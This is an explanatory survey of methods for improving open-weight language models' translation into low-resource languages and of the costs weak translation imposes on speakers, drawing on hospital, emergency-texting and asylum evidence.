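None of the comparisons above includes Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 4, two large open-weight models released in October 2026. Their predecessors' results are a reasonable guide for French or Japanese, but only a direct test would show how well they translate Yoruba or Quechua, because developers change the mix of languages in their training text from one version to the next and rarely publish it.

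The 2026 WMT competition could supply part of the answer. It added translation from English into Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland, and into Ladin and Ligurian, two small Romance languages of northern Italy (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh were also new. People judge the translations (WMT, 2026), so the results don't depend on metrics that work badly for these languages.

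The three smallest languages also test different things. Ladin and Ligurian resemble Italian, so a model can use some of what it learned from Italian to translate them, while Northern Sámi is only distantly related to Finnish and has many word forms. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a Northern Sámi entry that combines dictionaries with hand-written grammatical rules, a technique older than neural translation. Writing such rules requires people who know the language well, but no parallel text.

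## Methods that narrow the gap

A developer who wants better translation into Wolof or Odia can train an open-weight model further or include translated sentences in its prompt.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting the next token, using new text in the languages that need improvement. Developers have disagreed about how much of that text should be translations. Cui and colleagues tested five options on Gemma 2 9B in 28 languages, using only monolingual text, only sentence pairs, or one of three mixtures of the two. The target was 2 billion tokens per language, but some languages didn't have enough text to reach it. Each pair was a sentence followed by its translation, with the two languages in random order so that the model trained on both directions. The team then fine-tuned every version, training it briefly on 196,000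 translation requests with good answers.

Monolingual text alone raised the average score but made translation worse for large languages, especially into English. Adding sentence pairs in any proportion helped considerably. As the share of pairs grew, translation kept improving for the 18 languages with the most resources, but not for the other ten. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model can already read and write the large languages and mostly needs to learn to connect them, but still has to learn to write languages such as Khmer.

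The recipe therefore fills each language's budget with sentence pairs first and uses monolingual text for whatever remains. This mix beat the others except in translation from the large languages into English. The resulting model, GemmaX2, scored 39.7 BLEU on FLORES when translating from English and 45.1 when translating into English, compared with 33.1 and 42.0 for Gemma 2.

Shang and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 3 in 46 languages, with budgets from 0.1 to 3 billion tokens per language. Scores rose with every increase, but by less each time, particularly in the larger models. These are the BLEU scores on FLORES+ before and after the full treatment:

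| Model size | From English: before | From English: after | Into English: before | Into English: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19.9 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| 4B | 31.9 | 39.6 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| 12B | 38.3 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

The smallest model gained five times as much as the largest when translating from English, which benefits people who can't run a large model. Some of the gain may be specific to this test, because the fine-tuning data included the FLORES development sentences, which come from the same sources as the test sentences.

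Few languages have this much text. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, an average FLORES sentence and its translation take roughly 70 tokens together, so 1 million pairs come to about 70 million tokens, less than even the smallest budget. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by also training on related languages. For *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024), researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on Finnish, Estonian, Latvian, Russian and English, and then on Livonian, Võro and Komi. They had 2.6 million characters of Livonian, less than an English Bible, and used each passage about four times.

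### A larger vocabulary and 1,600 languages

Developers can also extend a poor vocabulary during continued pretraining. For OMT-LLaMA, Alastruey and colleagues kept Llama 3's 128,000 tokens and continued byte-pair merging up to 256,000, using a text sample that gave small languages extra weight. They also changed the rule that divides text into words before merging, to handle rare scripts and accents better. Each new token's vector started as the average of the vectors of the old tokens it replaced. For the first 10,000 steps, they trained only the token vectors and the output layer. Across 212 languages, the average length of a FLORES+ sentence fell from 80.7 tokens to 44.8.

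The team tested the change by training two copies of Llama 3.2 1B on the same mix of data for the same number of steps, one with each vocabulary. With the larger vocabulary, average ChrF++ rose from 17.8 to 22.5 from English and from 35.9 to 38.7 into English. Unlike correlations between vocabulary and quality, this experiment shows that a better vocabulary causes better translation. It probably overstates the effect of the tokens themselves, because the larger vocabulary splits sentences into fewer tokens, so the same number of training steps covered more text.

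The training text for 1,600 languages included Bible translations, a collection of dictionaries with about 2 billion entries, a reconstruction of NLLB-200's data, and web text, with at most 50,000 documents per language. The team thought a model that learned to write from the Bible would sound unnatural, so they also tried two automatic ways to get translation pairs from ordinary web pages.

One was mining, which searches for sentences with similar vectors, the method that also found translations in PaLM's training text. It found only about 100,000 sentence pairs in some 60 languages, and average ChrF++ into English rose from 42.09 to 42.16. That gain is too small to matter, though Alastruey and colleagues describe it as an improvement.

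The other was to translate web text with NLLB-200 and an early version of their own model. They discarded pairs whose halves had dissimilar vectors, and outputs that copied the source. Adding the remaining pairs to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised ChrF++ from 20.0 to 24.3 for translation into the extremely low tier, and from 38.2 to 41.3 for translation from that tier into English. Adding more pairs didn't always help. For translation from the extremely low tier into English, the score peaked at 41.1 when machine-made pairs supplied a fifth of the training text, and fell to 39.9 when they supplied three quarters. Scores for larger languages kept improving, presumably because the machine translations were better there.

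The full 8-billion-parameter model was trained for up to 50,000 steps on 256 graphics processors, then fine-tuned, and then trained with reinforcement learning, which favours translations that score well on automatic metrics. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised xCOMET on BOUQuET from 0.725 to 0.741 for translation into English and left it roughly level for translation from English (0.621 before, 0.616 after). Most of the improvement over Llama 3 must therefore have come before these two stages.

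### Fine-tuning on small sets of translations

Fine-tuning needs far less text than continued pretraining, but it works well only if the model already has some command of the language. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on as few as 32 sentence pairs, which was enough for it to match or beat similar-sized general-purpose chat models across 11 directions between large languages. Increasing the training set from 32 pairs to 1,024 added 2 COMET points, and increasing it to 75,000 added another half point. Since 32 pairs are too few to teach a model a language, they must mainly have shown it what task to perform.

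The same team then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,024 examples in Icelandic or Hausa, neither of which is on Meta's list of training languages. Translation improved only slightly. The model produced words in the right language, but the translations often strayed far from the source's meaning. The team also advises against fine-tuning only on translations into English, because models trained that way did much worse when translating out of English, often repeating the source sentence.

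Sälevä and Lignos (2026), in *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?*, found that mainstream multilingual models couldn't usefully translate between Northern Sámi and Finnish without training, whatever the settings. They also found that training on relatively small amounts of parallel data improved translation in both directions.

When no parallel data exists, people have to write it. For a set called MeDLEy, Alastruey and colleagues had linguists compose 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, that together use 61 grammatical functions, such as showing respect or stating where something is. Professionals translated them into 109 low-resource languages, starting from whichever of eight larger languages suited them. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MeDLEy and on two similar sets known as SMOL, and measured ChrF++ on BOUQuET in Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Ganda:

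| Model | Training data | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MeDLEy | 22.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MeDLEy and SMOL | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | none added | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | MeDLEy | 30.6 | 43.4 |

A few thousand careful translations gave Llama some ability to translate low-resource languages that it previously could not, but it still performed worse than a translation system that had already trained on them. MeDLEy improved NLLB-200's translations only into English.

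Careful data selection can also help models learn more from a small training set. In *MERIT*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on experts' ratings and used it to choose which translation pairs to keep for five Southeast Asian languages, including Lao and Burmese. Their 3-billion-parameter model used 22.8% of the original data and outperformed much larger ones. It translated only into Chinese, which its base model, Qwen2.5, already wrote well, so the result is weak evidence about translation into Lao.

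### Learning from a stronger model

Many languages have news archives and dictionaries but few translations. Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to translate such text and then trains a small model on the resulting pairs. Song and colleagues collected 621,033 Luxembourgish sentences and used three teachers, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and NLLB-200, to translate them into English. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the pairs in both directions.

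The untrained models scored only 5 to 6 BLEU into Luxembourgish in the paper's detailed results, not the 30 or so given in its main text. With GPT-4o mini as teacher, Gemma 2 2B changed as follows:

| Model | News: into Luxembourgish | News: into English | FLORES: into Luxembourgish | FLORES: into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untrained | 5.8 | 27.1 | 4.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, distilled | 44.6 | 65.4 | 23.5 | 42.7 |
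| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.4 | 54.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 20.0 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 48.5 |

The news scores overstate the distilled model's quality because it was trained on earlier articles of the same kind and scored against references generated by a GPT model and checked manually. On FLORES, the fairer test, the 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat a model 35 times its size but scored below NLLB-200.

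Training on all the sentences instead of a quarter of them nearly doubled BLEU into Luxembourgish, while training on 1% of them (about 6,000) gave only a modest gain. LoRA, which reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights, reached only about 13 BLEU on the news set. The training also lowered Gemma's average on a set of English comprehension tests from 0.67 to between 0.59 and 0.62, which the paper describes as minor.

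Distillation can pass on only what the teacher can do. Students of NLLB-200 inherited its tendency to stop in the middle of a translation. For Khasi, a language of northeast India that NLLB-200 doesn't cover, the team used 10,000 sentences and again had Gemma 3 27B grade the results from 0 to 1. Grades for translations into Khasi rose from 0.00 to 0.17 with Llama 3.3 as teacher, and to 0.51 with GPT-4o mini. Gemma's grades for Khasi text are doubtful, but the gap between the teachers is wide.

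Machine-made pairs also add little where a model is already good. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that they raised the character-based score of OPUS-MT, a family of small open translation models, by 15 to 22 points between Finnish and Somali but brought no improvement between Finnish and Ukrainian.

### Back-translation

Back-translation does without the stronger teacher. The model translates a real sentence from the low-resource language into English, however badly, and then learns to produce the real sentence from its own English version. If *m* is the real sentence and *ŝ* the model's translation of it, training lowers

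$$L_{\text{bt}}(m)=-\log p(m\mid \hat{s})$$

In back-translation, the machine-made text is only ever the input, so the model never learns to imitate its own bad Swahili. But suppose it translates "Kliniki inafunguliwa saa tatu leo" ("The clinic opens at nine today") as "The clinic opens at three today", because "saa tatu" literally means "hour three". It then learns to produce a correct Swahili sentence from English that gives the wrong time. Back-translation therefore teaches a model to write a language more reliably than it teaches what the words mean, and some genuine translation pairs are necessary to teach the meanings accurately.

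The technique is older than language models, and Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested whether it still works on them. They took Llama 3.2 3B, 1,000 sentence pairs, and 40,000 monolingual sentences each in English and the other language. Training alternated one step on genuine pairs with four steps of back-translation, then switched direction. These are scores from XCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET, for Odia. The first two columns use sentences from the collection that supplied the training pairs:

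| Training | Into Odia | Into English | FLORES: into Odia | FLORES: into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs | 42.1 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| 10,000 pairs | 64.3 | 61.5 | 37.9 | 47.1 |
| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 58.7 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 51.1 |
| Back-translation, sampled | 66.3 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 38.9 |
| Back-translation, beam search | 72.6 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 52.0 |

The last two rows differ in how the model wrote its intermediate translations. With sampling, it picked each token partly at random, and with beam search, it kept the five most probable drafts as it went and used the best. Beam search is slower, but back-translation with it worked better than training on ten times as many genuine pairs.

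On FLORES into English, the sampled version scored below the model trained without monolingual text. Training in that direction uses Odia that the model generated itself, and generating Odia is the task it does worst. Low-quality text also hurt translation into English. When the Odia and English sentences came from a general web crawl, the score into English was 41.0, compared with 45.2 without back-translation, although the score into Odia still rose. Across five low-resource languages and two base models, the median gain over fine-tuning alone was 44% into the language and 7% into English. One of the models got 8% worse at translating Sanskrit into English.

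The method requires modest amounts of text. The score for translation into Odia rose from 42.1 without monolingual text to 61.0 with 20,000 sentences per language, 66.3 with 40,000 and 67.9 with 80,000. The method barely worked with no genuine pairs (23.1), but 100 pairs raised the score to 57.7. When Bathla and colleagues instead trained the model on its own translations as targets, it collapsed, and after three rounds 99% of its outputs for Odia contained no Odia script.

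Three people ranked translations of 110 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. In both Odia and Sanskrit, they ranked the system trained with back-translation first, the one trained on 10,000 sentence pairs second and the one trained on 1,000 pairs last. The gap between the top two was small, with average ranks of 1.70 and 1.84 for Odia. All the Odia systems did much worse on FLORES, where the best ChrF++ into Odia was only 24.8. Bathla and colleagues got these results with a form of LoRA, so Song and colleagues' advice against using LoRA for low-resource languages may apply only to their own set-up.

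### Retrieving similar translations

Retrieval adds example translations to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The developer stores sentence pairs in a searchable database, and the software finds pairs similar to each new sentence. Alastruey and colleagues' system splits the input into sentences and short phrases, then looks for matches to each one by shared words and by vector similarity. It keeps up to 80 examples that together cover as many of the input's words as possible. For "The clinic opens at nine", one example might contain the word for "clinic" and another might show how to state the hour.

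They tested this on 56 BOUQuET directions. These are ChrF++ scores without and with retrieval, by the number of examples stored for the direction:

| Model | Under 30,000 examples | 30,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 23.3 | 24.3 → 28.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.7 → 28.5 | 32.7 → 36.2 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 31.0 → 31.6 | 39.8 → 42.1 |

xCOMET hardly moved, by at most 0.01, so the gain may lie more in the choice of words than in overall meaning. Gains were also smaller for whole paragraphs, probably because most stored examples are single sentences or words.

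Retrieval works with closed models, which outsiders can't retrain, and a community can add a new translation and use it the same day. But 80 examples make a long prompt, and the languages that most need them often take the most tokens. The model must also be able to use the examples. In Bathla's study, five retrieved examples didn't help Llama 3.2 3B translate into Odia without fine-tuning (it scored 19.0 with them and 20.1 without), but they raised the score of the model fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs from 42.1 to 49.1.

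### The methods side by side

Alastruey and colleagues compared fine-tuning, retrieval and broad continued pretraining on the same languages. They chose 20 that OMT-LLaMA handled badly, among them Wolof, Yoruba, Purepecha and Mískito, with roughly 11,000 examples or more for each, including dictionary entries and Bible verses. They used these examples for fine-tuning, for retrieval, or for both, starting either from the original Llama 3.1 8B or from OMT-LLaMA. These are the average ChrF++ scores on BOUQuET:

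| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| with retrieval | 17.5 | 22.9 |
| with fine-tuning | 19.4 | 26.4 |
| with both | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| with fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| with both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's score for translation from English, and adding retrieval gained less than a point. Even with both, Llama scored below an OMT-LLaMA that had received neither. Continued pretraining on many languages, with a suitable vocabulary, evidently helped in a way that fine-tuning and retrieval did not. The comparison is uneven because OMT-LLaMA was also trained on far more text, but a small team doesn't have to repeat that work if it can start from a model that someone else has already trained on many languages.

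The best addition to OMT-LLaMA depends on the direction of translation. Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval in translation from English, where the model has to write the other language. In translation into English, retrieval raised the score by 6 points and fine-tuning lowered it by one. The team suspects that fine-tuning hurt because the same English sentences, from the Bible and MeDLEy, recurred with translations in many languages. Anyone who needs both directions should probably use both methods.

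### How much text, and who can check it

The amounts these studies used give a rough idea of what each method requires for one language:

| Method | Monolingual text | Translated text | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 100 million to 3 billion tokens, including any pairs | as much as exists | many graphics processors |
| Fine-tuning | none | about 2,000 sentences for a first result, tens of thousands for a good one | a model with some grasp of the language |
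| Distillation | 10,000 to 600,000 sentences | none | a teacher that can read the language |
| Back-translation | 20,000 to 80,000 sentences | 100 to 1,000 pairs | well-edited text |
| Retrieval | none | 30,000 pairs or more for a clear gain | room in the prompt |

About 2,000 of the languages in Alastruey and colleagues' five tiers have enough sentence pairs for back-translation, though often most of those pairs are Bible verses. For the rest, someone would have to write translations before back-translation could be used.

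People who can do that are hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues explain that the most fluent speakers of many small languages are older and also speak a national language such as Spanish, while younger people who have moved to cities for work or study know English but are less fluent in their community's language. Agencies that worked only from English produced poorer translations at higher cost and failed to deliver much of what the team had ordered. For the smallest languages, the team relied mainly on outside agencies to check the work, and it warns that errors are probably more common in those languages.

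Without such speakers, a developer can't tell whether any of these methods has worked. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), a study of continued training for the languages of Norway, needed a test of translation from English into Northern Sámi, but the public collection its team used had only 53 sentences left after they removed duplicates and empty entries. With so few sentences, two or three lucky translations can decide which model looks better.

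## What the gap costs speakers

Most studies of how weak translation affects people cover commercial services such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Azure translator. Open-weight models are weak in many of the same languages, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a clinic or city could expect from adopting one.

### Who lacks a well-supported language

SIL International estimates that about a billion people, 12% of humanity, speak none of the 200 largest languages, even as a second language. Those 200 make up about 3% of the world's 7,000 languages. Many more people depend on a second language, because over four billion grew up speaking a language outside the 20 largest.

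These figures overstate coverage, because a language with many speakers can still have little text online. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but are scarce online.

People also often have a limited command of their second language. Someone who can bargain in French at a market may not be able to describe chest pain or follow instructions for a medicine in French. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", and many of them presumably speak some. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links limited English with poorer understanding of medical information, poorer adherence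 to treatment and more frequent serious safety events. These are correlations, and people with limited English may also differ from other patients in income or insurance.

People often learn a national or former colonial language at school or in a city job, so those who speak only a small language are likely to be older, rural or less schooled. Nobody has good counts of them. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that data on second-language speakers are often missing or incomplete, and that low literacy can keep many people from using AI even where the official language is well supported.

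### AI use by country and language

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, starting from usage data on its own products and adjusting for internet access, population and the mix of devices. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind the estimates, lists 19 products that count, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral. The last two also publish open weights, but the measure misses anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

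The first three rows of this table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, which summarized Microsoft's next report in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
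| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has hardly changed because use is growing at about the same relative rate in both. Much of the gap comes from internet access rather than language. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among internet users, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South use AI, a ratio of 1.3.

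Misra and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, tried to isolate the effect of language. They labelled 147 countries and economies by how much web text exists in each one's main language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language was low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. When they gave extra weight to other countries that resembled the low-resource group in income, electricity, internet access and age structure, the difference shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8.

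Language is therefore associated with less than a fifth of the raw difference. The paper describes the remaining gap as about 20% of the low-resource countries' own share. The gap is 17% when measured against the 12.1% share that the model predicts for them without the language barrier.

Even this estimate is uncertain. The team calculated it four ways and got results from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of the confidence intervals include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much statistical information as about 21 countries. The analysis also leaves out schooling, which affects both AI use and the languages people know. The data show only a correlation, although the paper calls language an independent barrier.

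Labelling each country with a single language is a further problem. Benin, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, although many people there speak something else at home. This probably makes the estimated gap too small, because it puts poorly served countries in the comparison group. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger gaps with other labelling rules.

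Four countries with similar incomes show how loosely use follows language. The labels come from Misra and colleagues and the other figures from *Measuring AI Diffusion*:

| Country | Resource level of main language | GDP per person | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | low | $8,053 | 6.2% |
| Belarus | high | $7,829 | 7.6% |
| Azerbaijan | mid | $7,126 | 14.2% |
| Albania | mid | $8,575 | 15.8% |

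Armenia fits the language explanation but Belarus doesn't, possibly because some AI companies don't offer their services there.

Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan. Microsoft attributes the growth in Asia partly to models that handle local languages better, and notes that use of ChatGPT in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But Microsoft also mentions other changes, such as new image features and Japanese government policies. Use also grew by more than 30% in Thailand, Mongolia and Laos, whose languages are not among the 14 in the test Microsoft uses to show progress. Misra and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025 and found no significant change in the language gap.

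### People who write in English instead

Country totals don't show which language people use with a chatbot. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They included up to 250 regular users from each of 227 countries and territories. To identify the language of each conversation, they used GlotLID, the program that Alastruey's team used to catch translations in the wrong language.

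In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, it was larger. African languages were hardly used. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were used less than a hundredth as much as English. These included Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Above that score, use rose with performance.

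This pattern fits the idea that people switch to English when a chatbot handles their own language badly, but other explanations fit too. Early users tend to be better educated, so they are more likely than their neighbours to know English. Schoolwork was the main use for most people in two thirds of the countries, and many African schools teach in English or French. Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive. The sample also contains only people who came back at least five times, so someone who tried Copilot in Hausa, got nonsense and gave up would not appear in it.

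Schoolwork made up a larger share of use in poorer countries (its rank correlation with income per person was −0.64). If language does hold people back, many of those held back are students.

### Errors in hospital instructions

The best evidence on high-stakes translation comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of the hospital's discharge instructions for families and had each translated into four languages, both by professionals and by Azure AI Translator, a commercial neural translation system. They split the instructions into 148 sections. Other professional translators scored both versions of each section without knowing which was which, and the same person always scored both.

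An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. In one section, a warning to check the position of a nasogastric tube before each feeding became a warning about a "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became changes in poetry. A third omitted the instruction to take rescue medication. The table shows how many sections, and how many full sets of instructions, had at least one such error:

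| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Full sets: machine | Full sets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Both versions started from the same English text, so the design isolates the effect of the translation method. It doesn't measure harm, because no patient received the translations and the scorers judged only what an error might do. The scorers were also strict, and found an impactful error in more than half of the professional Chinese sets.

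Translation quality only partly follows the amount of text available in each language. Somali, with the least, did worst by far, and the supplier offered no way to adapt its Somali system to the hospital's vocabulary. But Chinese did worse than Vietnamese, although models have far more Chinese to learn from. Martos and colleagues point to differences in sentence structure between English and Chinese. They had adapted the Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese systems with the hospital's own translated documents, but used the adapted version only for Vietnamese, the only language in which bilingual staff found it better.

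Chinese did better in a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues, which the review *Beyond translation* describes. More than 90% of the sentences that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated into Spanish and Chinese had no error that could affect a patient's understanding. Part of the conflict comes from scoring single sentences rather than whole sections. If 90% of sentences are safe and errors fall at random, a section of three or four sentences has a 27% to 34% chance of containing an error. The rest may come from the different tools and from how strictly each team scored. In the same study, about 89% of ChatGPT-4's Russian sentences and 80% of Google Translate's were accurate, so translation into a language with plenty of text isn't always safe either.

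A language model may be safer than an older translation system. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations, while the other two each produced potentially harmful output in two categories. Most score differences were not statistically significant, but ChatGPT-4 scored significantly higher than Google Translate in Albanian. All three tools mistranslated medical terms and acronyms.

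The Seattle hospital instead preferred the conventional system after trying a language model on two sets of instructions per language, partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent content. Two sets are too few to show which is better, and the hospital would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

### Emergency texts and asylum claims

The emergency centre in a US city of 900,000 people introduced automatic translation for text messages to 911 in 55 languages. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe visiting the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues who work with refugees and who tested the service in their own languages. The software company says it uses Microsoft Azure, so this too is a commercial system.

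The service listed Arabic and Nepali as supported, but the testers for both languages had trouble using it. The system handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and had difficulty with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. The Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A service can therefore list a language as supported even when speakers can't use the service in the way they normally write.

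Neither the dispatcher nor the person texting can easily notice a translation mistake. The dispatcher sees the original message and its English translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting doesn't see the translation or which language the system has detected, and isn't told that a machine is translating. The supplier had given the staff no accuracy figures, and nobody was checking the translations afterwards.

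Court and colleagues report no emergency that went wrong. Their evidence comes from two visits to one centre and a few test messages sent during the second. The service supplements telephone interpreters, which the centre used for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. But a local news report told residents that they could text in their own language instead of relying on interpreters. If people believe that, some could get worse help than before.

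The asylum evidence consists of individual cases, most of them from Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes an Afghan woman's affidavit in which a machine had changed every "I" to "we". US authorities rejected her application. Another applicant described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also a common way to refer to one's father. That case was in Spanish, where machine translation is usually strong.

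One of the group's translators estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems with machine translation, according to The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023). The journalist Andrew Deck told PBS that machine translation struggles with idioms, dialects and slang, and that these problems are worse in Pashto and Dari. The group also reported mistranslations in the Haitian Creole version of the US government's border app.

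These cases show that serious errors reach official documents, but not how often, since people come to the group when they need help and a translator's estimate from memory isn't a count. They also don't establish that an error caused a rejection, because many claims fail for other reasons. All date from 2023 or earlier and involve older systems. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, which tests language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, argues that mistranslations still create "inconsistencies" that officials use to deny claims. The group provides human translation and campaigns for more of it, so independent figures would carry more weight.

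### When a mediocre translation helps

If a hospital rejects a flawed translation, the family may get a page in English instead, because a good translation isn't always available. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional written translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases and usually several days, by which time the family has gone home.

*Beyond translation* cites evidence that language assistance of any kind improves patients' comprehension, satisfaction and adherence to treatment, compared with improvised efforts. This supports offering some assistance, but "any kind" includes human interpreters, so it is weak evidence that bad machine translation helps. Imperfect machine interpretation often reassures patients, which is a mixed benefit if the translation is wrong, while clinicians worry more about errors.

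The benefit is clear for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model, translate 100 sets of instructions. Spanish-speaking physicians and interpreters judged the translations accurate. In Seattle, too, serious errors were no more common in machine translations into Spanish than in professional ones, although the machine translations read less smoothly.

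None of these hospital studies compared families who got a flawed translation into a low-resource language with families who got only English. Which group would fare better probably depends on whether readers know when to doubt the translation. Research cited in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that clumsy wording lowers people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does. Azure's Somali scored 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so a Somali parent might well distrust it and call the hospital. A newer model that writes fluent Somali but still confuses a feeding tube with a test tube could be more dangerous.

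Rough translation is also more defensible for understanding what people say than for telling them what to do. Models are better at translating into English, and a clinician who receives a rough English version of a patient's message can ask about anything that looks odd. A patient reading translated instructions at home may have no one to ask. Low-stakes uses are easier still to defend. In a survey cited in the same paper, UK residents were highly satisfied with machine translation for everyday purposes.

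### Worse answers to other questions

Speakers also lose out when they ask a model for something other than a translation. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the accuracy of 15 language models on MMLU-ProX, which has the same questions in 29 languages:

| Region of the languages | Number of languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6% |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1% |
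| Africa | 5 | 41.3% |

Because the questions are the same, the differences come from the language or from flaws in the translated questions, not from differences between users. This evidence is therefore stronger than the comparisons between countries. However, the test covers only exam questions, and an average over 15 models doesn't show how open-weight models compare with commercial ones.

The score gap can disappear within a few years for large languages. On an older version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English, according to Microsoft. These are commercial models, and Japanese has plenty of training text, so the same progress isn't guaranteed for Yoruba.

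The penalty also varies by model. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* tested models on medical cases in Polish and English, scoring the diagnoses they suggested, the evidence they gave for each and the tests they recommended. Some models did much better in English, while others showed little difference. For models that did much better in English, the study suggests translating the case into English first.

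The workaround of translating a question into English and the answer back is less useful in a low-resource language. Translation into English was passable for only 440 of the 1,560 languages in Alastruey and colleagues' Bible test, even with their own model, and translating the answer back into the user's language is harder.

### Machine translations that become training text

Bad translations can also damage future models. A volunteer who wants to expand a small Wikipedia can run English articles through a translation model and publish the results. If the model gets a clinic's opening hour wrong in Swahili, a developer who later collects Swahili text from the web may train a new model on that error.

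Because machine-made web pages aren't labeled as such, a model trained on them learns to write the machine's mistakes. Back-translation avoids this by using machine-made text only as input.

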